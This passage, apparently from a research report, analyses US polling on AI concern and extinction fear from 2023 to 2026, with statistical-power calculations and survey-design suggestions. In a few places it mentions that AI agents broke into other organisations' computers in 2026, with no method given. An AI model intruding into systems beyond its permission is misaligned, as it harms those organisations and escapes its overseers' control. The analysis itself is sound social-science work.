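|---|---|
| 531, from splitting a sample of 1,063 | 8.6 points |
| 1,200, about the size of one group in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment | 5.7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 39,200 | 1.0 point |

A trial that split a sample the size of Trippenbach and colleagues' into two groups could therefore reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more, far larger than the usual effect of a political advertisement. This doesn't invalidate their ranking, because each participant compared messages directly. But a campaign that ran a two-group trial of that size and found no effect couldn't conclude that its film had failed.

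A positive result from a small trial can also mislead. With 531 people in each group, a difference must be about six points to be statistically significant. If the film's true effect is one point, any trial that finds a significant benefit will overstate it at least sixfold. Organisations are more likely to publicise such a trial than one that found no significant effect, so published effects of persuasion will tend to be too large.

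Researchers need fewer people if they also measure opinions beforehand. With a correlation of 0.7 between the earlier and later answers, the number needed falls by about half, to roughly 20,000 in each group.

That is still far more than any experiment on AI risk has used, though campaigns could afford it. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request from Social Change Lab, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruiting the full 78,400 people would cost about $645,000. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend nearly twice as much on advertisements in North Carolina alone.

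## Polls before and after major coverage

There are few experiments on AI risk, but pollsters have questioned Americans about AI many times since 2023. When they ask the same question before and after a burst of coverage, they can see whether opinion changed, but not whether the coverage caused the change.

Most surveys of attitudes to AI also capture a single moment rather than tracking change over time, according to the research site Our World in Data. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find that the opinion studies they reviewed almost never covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI most relevant to extinction risk.

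### General concern

Pew, a nonprofit that runs its own surveys, has asked the same question since 2021. People choose whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned, as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

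| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has changed little since. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all date from 2023, but many people also tried ChatGPT for the first time that year. Annual surveys can't separate the effect of those events from the effect of using ChatGPT.

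Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. Most of the change came from conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points, and liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%. Alarming news should have raised concern in both parties, unless they were reading very different news. Democrats' concern began to rise only in the 2025 survey, after Donald Trump had returned to office and backed rapid AI development. Many people may therefore have taken their views from their party rather than from the coverage.

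Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed people from 22 to 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so its polling can't yet show how that summer's events affected opinion. Gallup (2026), polling with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Semafor reported that rise in July, so opinion was already becoming more negative before the detailed reports on the attack came out in August.

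Two Ipsos polls for Reuters came closer to the events. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of respondents in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic between the two polls, and the reports on the Hugging Face attack may also have come out between them.

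A margin of error is the range within which chance in choosing respondents would usually keep a result. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give an answer, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults in September, so the margin on 39% is 2.68 points. If the August sample was the same size, the margin on 36% is 2.63 points. The margin of the difference is larger than either:

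√(2.68² + 2.63²) ≈ 3.8 points

The change is 3 points, give or take 3.8, so it could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. The real range is wider because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. The September figure was the highest since Reuters began asking in March, but that could be due to chance. To detect a 3-point change reliably, each poll would need about 4,100 people.

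Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, also reported little change since March, with 53% of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The resignation and the break-ins probably shifted general attitudes to AI only slightly, if at all.

### Fear of extinction

People can come to dislike AI without fearing that it will kill them. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table combines respondents who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned. The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023) and the last figure from YouGov (2025). The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing site that reported the survey.

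| Date | People surveyed | Concerned | Prominent warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Just after the pause letter |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | Just after the pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | After Hinton, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | During the lull |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Still during the lull |

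Concern was 3 points lower in November 2023 than in April, which is evidence against a lasting effect from the warnings in May. There is no reading from before the pause letter, which may already have raised concern by April. Concern could also have risen in June and faded by the autumn, as the effects of advertisements tend to do.

By December 2024 concern had fallen another 7 points, more than chance would easily explain. That drop fits the idea that people worry less when news coverage fades, but the rebound in 2025 fits it less well. YouGov found 37% concerned in March and 43% in June, although no warning on the scale of 2023's had appeared in between. The 6-point rise only just exceeds the margin of error for the difference, which is about 5.7 points if March's poll had a similar margin to June's (about 4 points). Over the same three months, the share expecting AI to have a negative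 effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, so fear of extinction may have risen along with general dislike of AI.

By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about extinction, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44% over the same period. Pew found the same political pattern for general concern. Much of the rise among liberals could have happened before anyone had heard of Coxon.

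Other pollsters have used their own wording and got very different results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey for the magazine *The Argument*. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covered a poll that Public First, a London research firm, conducted for Politico.

| Client | Date and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
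| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These polls asked different questions, so they don't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled in four months. Someone who has thought all year that there is a 10% chance of disaster could reasonably tell *The Argument* that extinction is unlikely, Politico that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. The 63% in the Politico poll includes 26% who chose "moderate" and only 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Headlines can blur the difference further. Common Dreams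 ran *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but some of the people who saw a moderate risk may not have been afraid at all.

### Who puts AI first

Jain's survey also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but didn't name AI among their top two issues. About 2% expected extinction and did name AI. The other 4% presumably named AI for different reasons, such as jobs.

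A quarter of voters thus accept the most alarming claim of groups campaigning for a ban, but are unlikely to base their vote on it. The survey doesn't show why. Some may think that extinction is centuries away or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have told the pollster it was likely without having thought about it much.

Coxon's resignation could have made AI a higher priority for these voters. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But people can follow a story without ranking it above the cost of living, and no one appears to have published new results for *The Argument*'s question since September. The effect on how high a priority voters give AI, which matters most to politicians, is therefore the least well measured.

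### Support for rules, a pause or a ban

Before the break-ins, most Americans wanted slower AI development. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* in May, found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% thought it was moving too slowly. In September, 55% told Ipsos that slowing down would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

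Support for a pause was between 57% and 69% in April 2023 and 48% in the Politico poll, but the questions were too different to show whether opinion changed. The 2023 question was about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while the Politico poll gave people a choice between pausing and continuing.

YouGov tested the effect of wording in 2023. It randomly gave people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause:

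- The plain question got 57% support and 22% opposition.
- A version that mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and its warning of "profound risks" got 61% and 19%.
- A version that added the letter's critics and their case for AI's benefits got 60% and 20%.

YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but with only about 330 people per version, the test could easily have missed a difference of 5 points. A few days earlier, YouGov had put the second version to its much larger sample and got 69%. In that survey, YouGov had first asked whether AI would become more intelligent than people, while in the later one it had first asked about nine possible causes of extinction. Earlier questions may therefore affect answers as much as wording does, though the two surveys also covered slightly different populations.

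Two questions about restricting advanced AI differ much more. Transformer reported that a poll the Future of Life Institute released with its October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked about superhuman AI. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems".

| | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Superhuman AI | Powerful AI systems |
| Strictest answer | Never develop it: 30% | Stop until their safety can be evaluated: 30% |
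| Next answer | Develop it only once there is confirmation that it can be safe and controlled: 34% | Slow down: 47% |
| Who paid | Presumably the institute | The university |

In the institute's poll, 64% would hold back the technology at least until someone had confirmed it was safe. In Quinnipiac's, only 30% would stop until someone could evaluate the risk. Many who wanted caution probably chose Quinnipiac's "slow down" option instead, as the events of 2026 are unlikely to have made people so much more relaxed. Quinnipiac's phrase "powerful AI systems" may also have reminded people of products they use, which superhuman AI would not. The two 30% figures are not comparable, because one is for a permanent ban and the other for a temporary stop.

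The institute wanted a prohibition until superintelligence was safe, and its poll offered an answer very close to that demand. A neutral pollster might have put the choices differently, though this doesn't make the result false. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Very few wanted AI stopped completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

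People who don't expect anyone to build superhuman AI may also think they would lose little if it were banned. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Some of them might hesitate to support a ban if they learned that MIRI's draft treaty would stop companies from training ordinary commercial models.

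### Whether extinction still comes last

The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranks last among the public's worries about AI. This is compatible with the large majorities for restrictions, because someone who wants AI companies to meet safety standards may be thinking of her job, her electricity bill or her child's chatbot. If pollsters ask whether she is also concerned about extinction, she can say yes, but if they ask her to rank her worries, she has to put some above others.

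YouGov found the same gap when it asked about technology in general. About 41% of respondents were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

A ranking also depends on what else is on the list. Clearer Thinking, a research group, asked about 16 concerns and found that people cared least about the suffering of AI systems. If Seismic had offered that choice, extinction might not have come last. Among nine possible causes of extinction in YouGov's April 2023 survey, AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change but ahead of asteroids.

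Nobody seems to have repeated Seismic's ranking since September 2026. The closest evidence is Quinnipiac's question about which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Even after a summer of news about agents breaking into computers, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents, though a third is a large share for a fear that had ranked last. CBS News also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting alone. Loss of control therefore still ranks below misuse, but misuse could include a terrorist who uses AI to design a plague that kills everyone. Neither poll made people choose between extinction and jobs, so campaigners who still assume that extinction comes last are relying on a finding from before the resignation.

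### What else changed

Even a clear movement in the polls would have several possible causes besides news coverage:

- People used AI more. By February 2026, 63% of Americans had tried it and 23% used it regularly, according to YouGov (2026). Experience doesn't push opinion in one direction. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users feared extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used AI. But in June 2025 weekly users were much more likely to expect AI to be good for society than bad for it.
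- Workers became more worried about their jobs. The share of employed Americans concerned that AI would make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024.
- Data centres became unpopular. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more people chose electricity costs as their biggest concern than job losses.
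- AI models really did break into other organisations' computers. Anyone who became more afraid in September may have been reacting to the break-ins themselves, which sensible reporters would have covered whatever Coxon did.
- Party politics changed. In a survey for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The divide isn't equally wide on every question, since 17% on each side told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

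### What a panel could add

Most of these polls interview different people each time. In a panel, researchers interview the same people again, so they can see who changed their mind as well as whether the average changed. If they also record what people read and watch, they can check whether someone became worried before or after starting to follow news about AI.

Asking the same people twice also makes small changes easier to detect, as it does in experiments. If earlier and later answers had the same correlation of 0.7, the margin of error on the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would shrink from 3.8 points to about 2.1, and the rise would be hard to dismiss as chance.

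The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 American adults the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, using a randomly recruited online panel. A third round would show how opinion had changed since just before the resignation. If the centre interviewed the same people and asked where they had heard about Coxon, it could compare those who saw a long television interview with those who saw only a shared post or nothing.

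That comparison would still be weaker than an experiment, because people choose their news. People are also bad at remembering what they have seen, so it would be better to record their website visits, with permission. Answering questions about AI every few months may also make people pay more attention to it. The centre could check for that by putting the same questions to a fresh sample.
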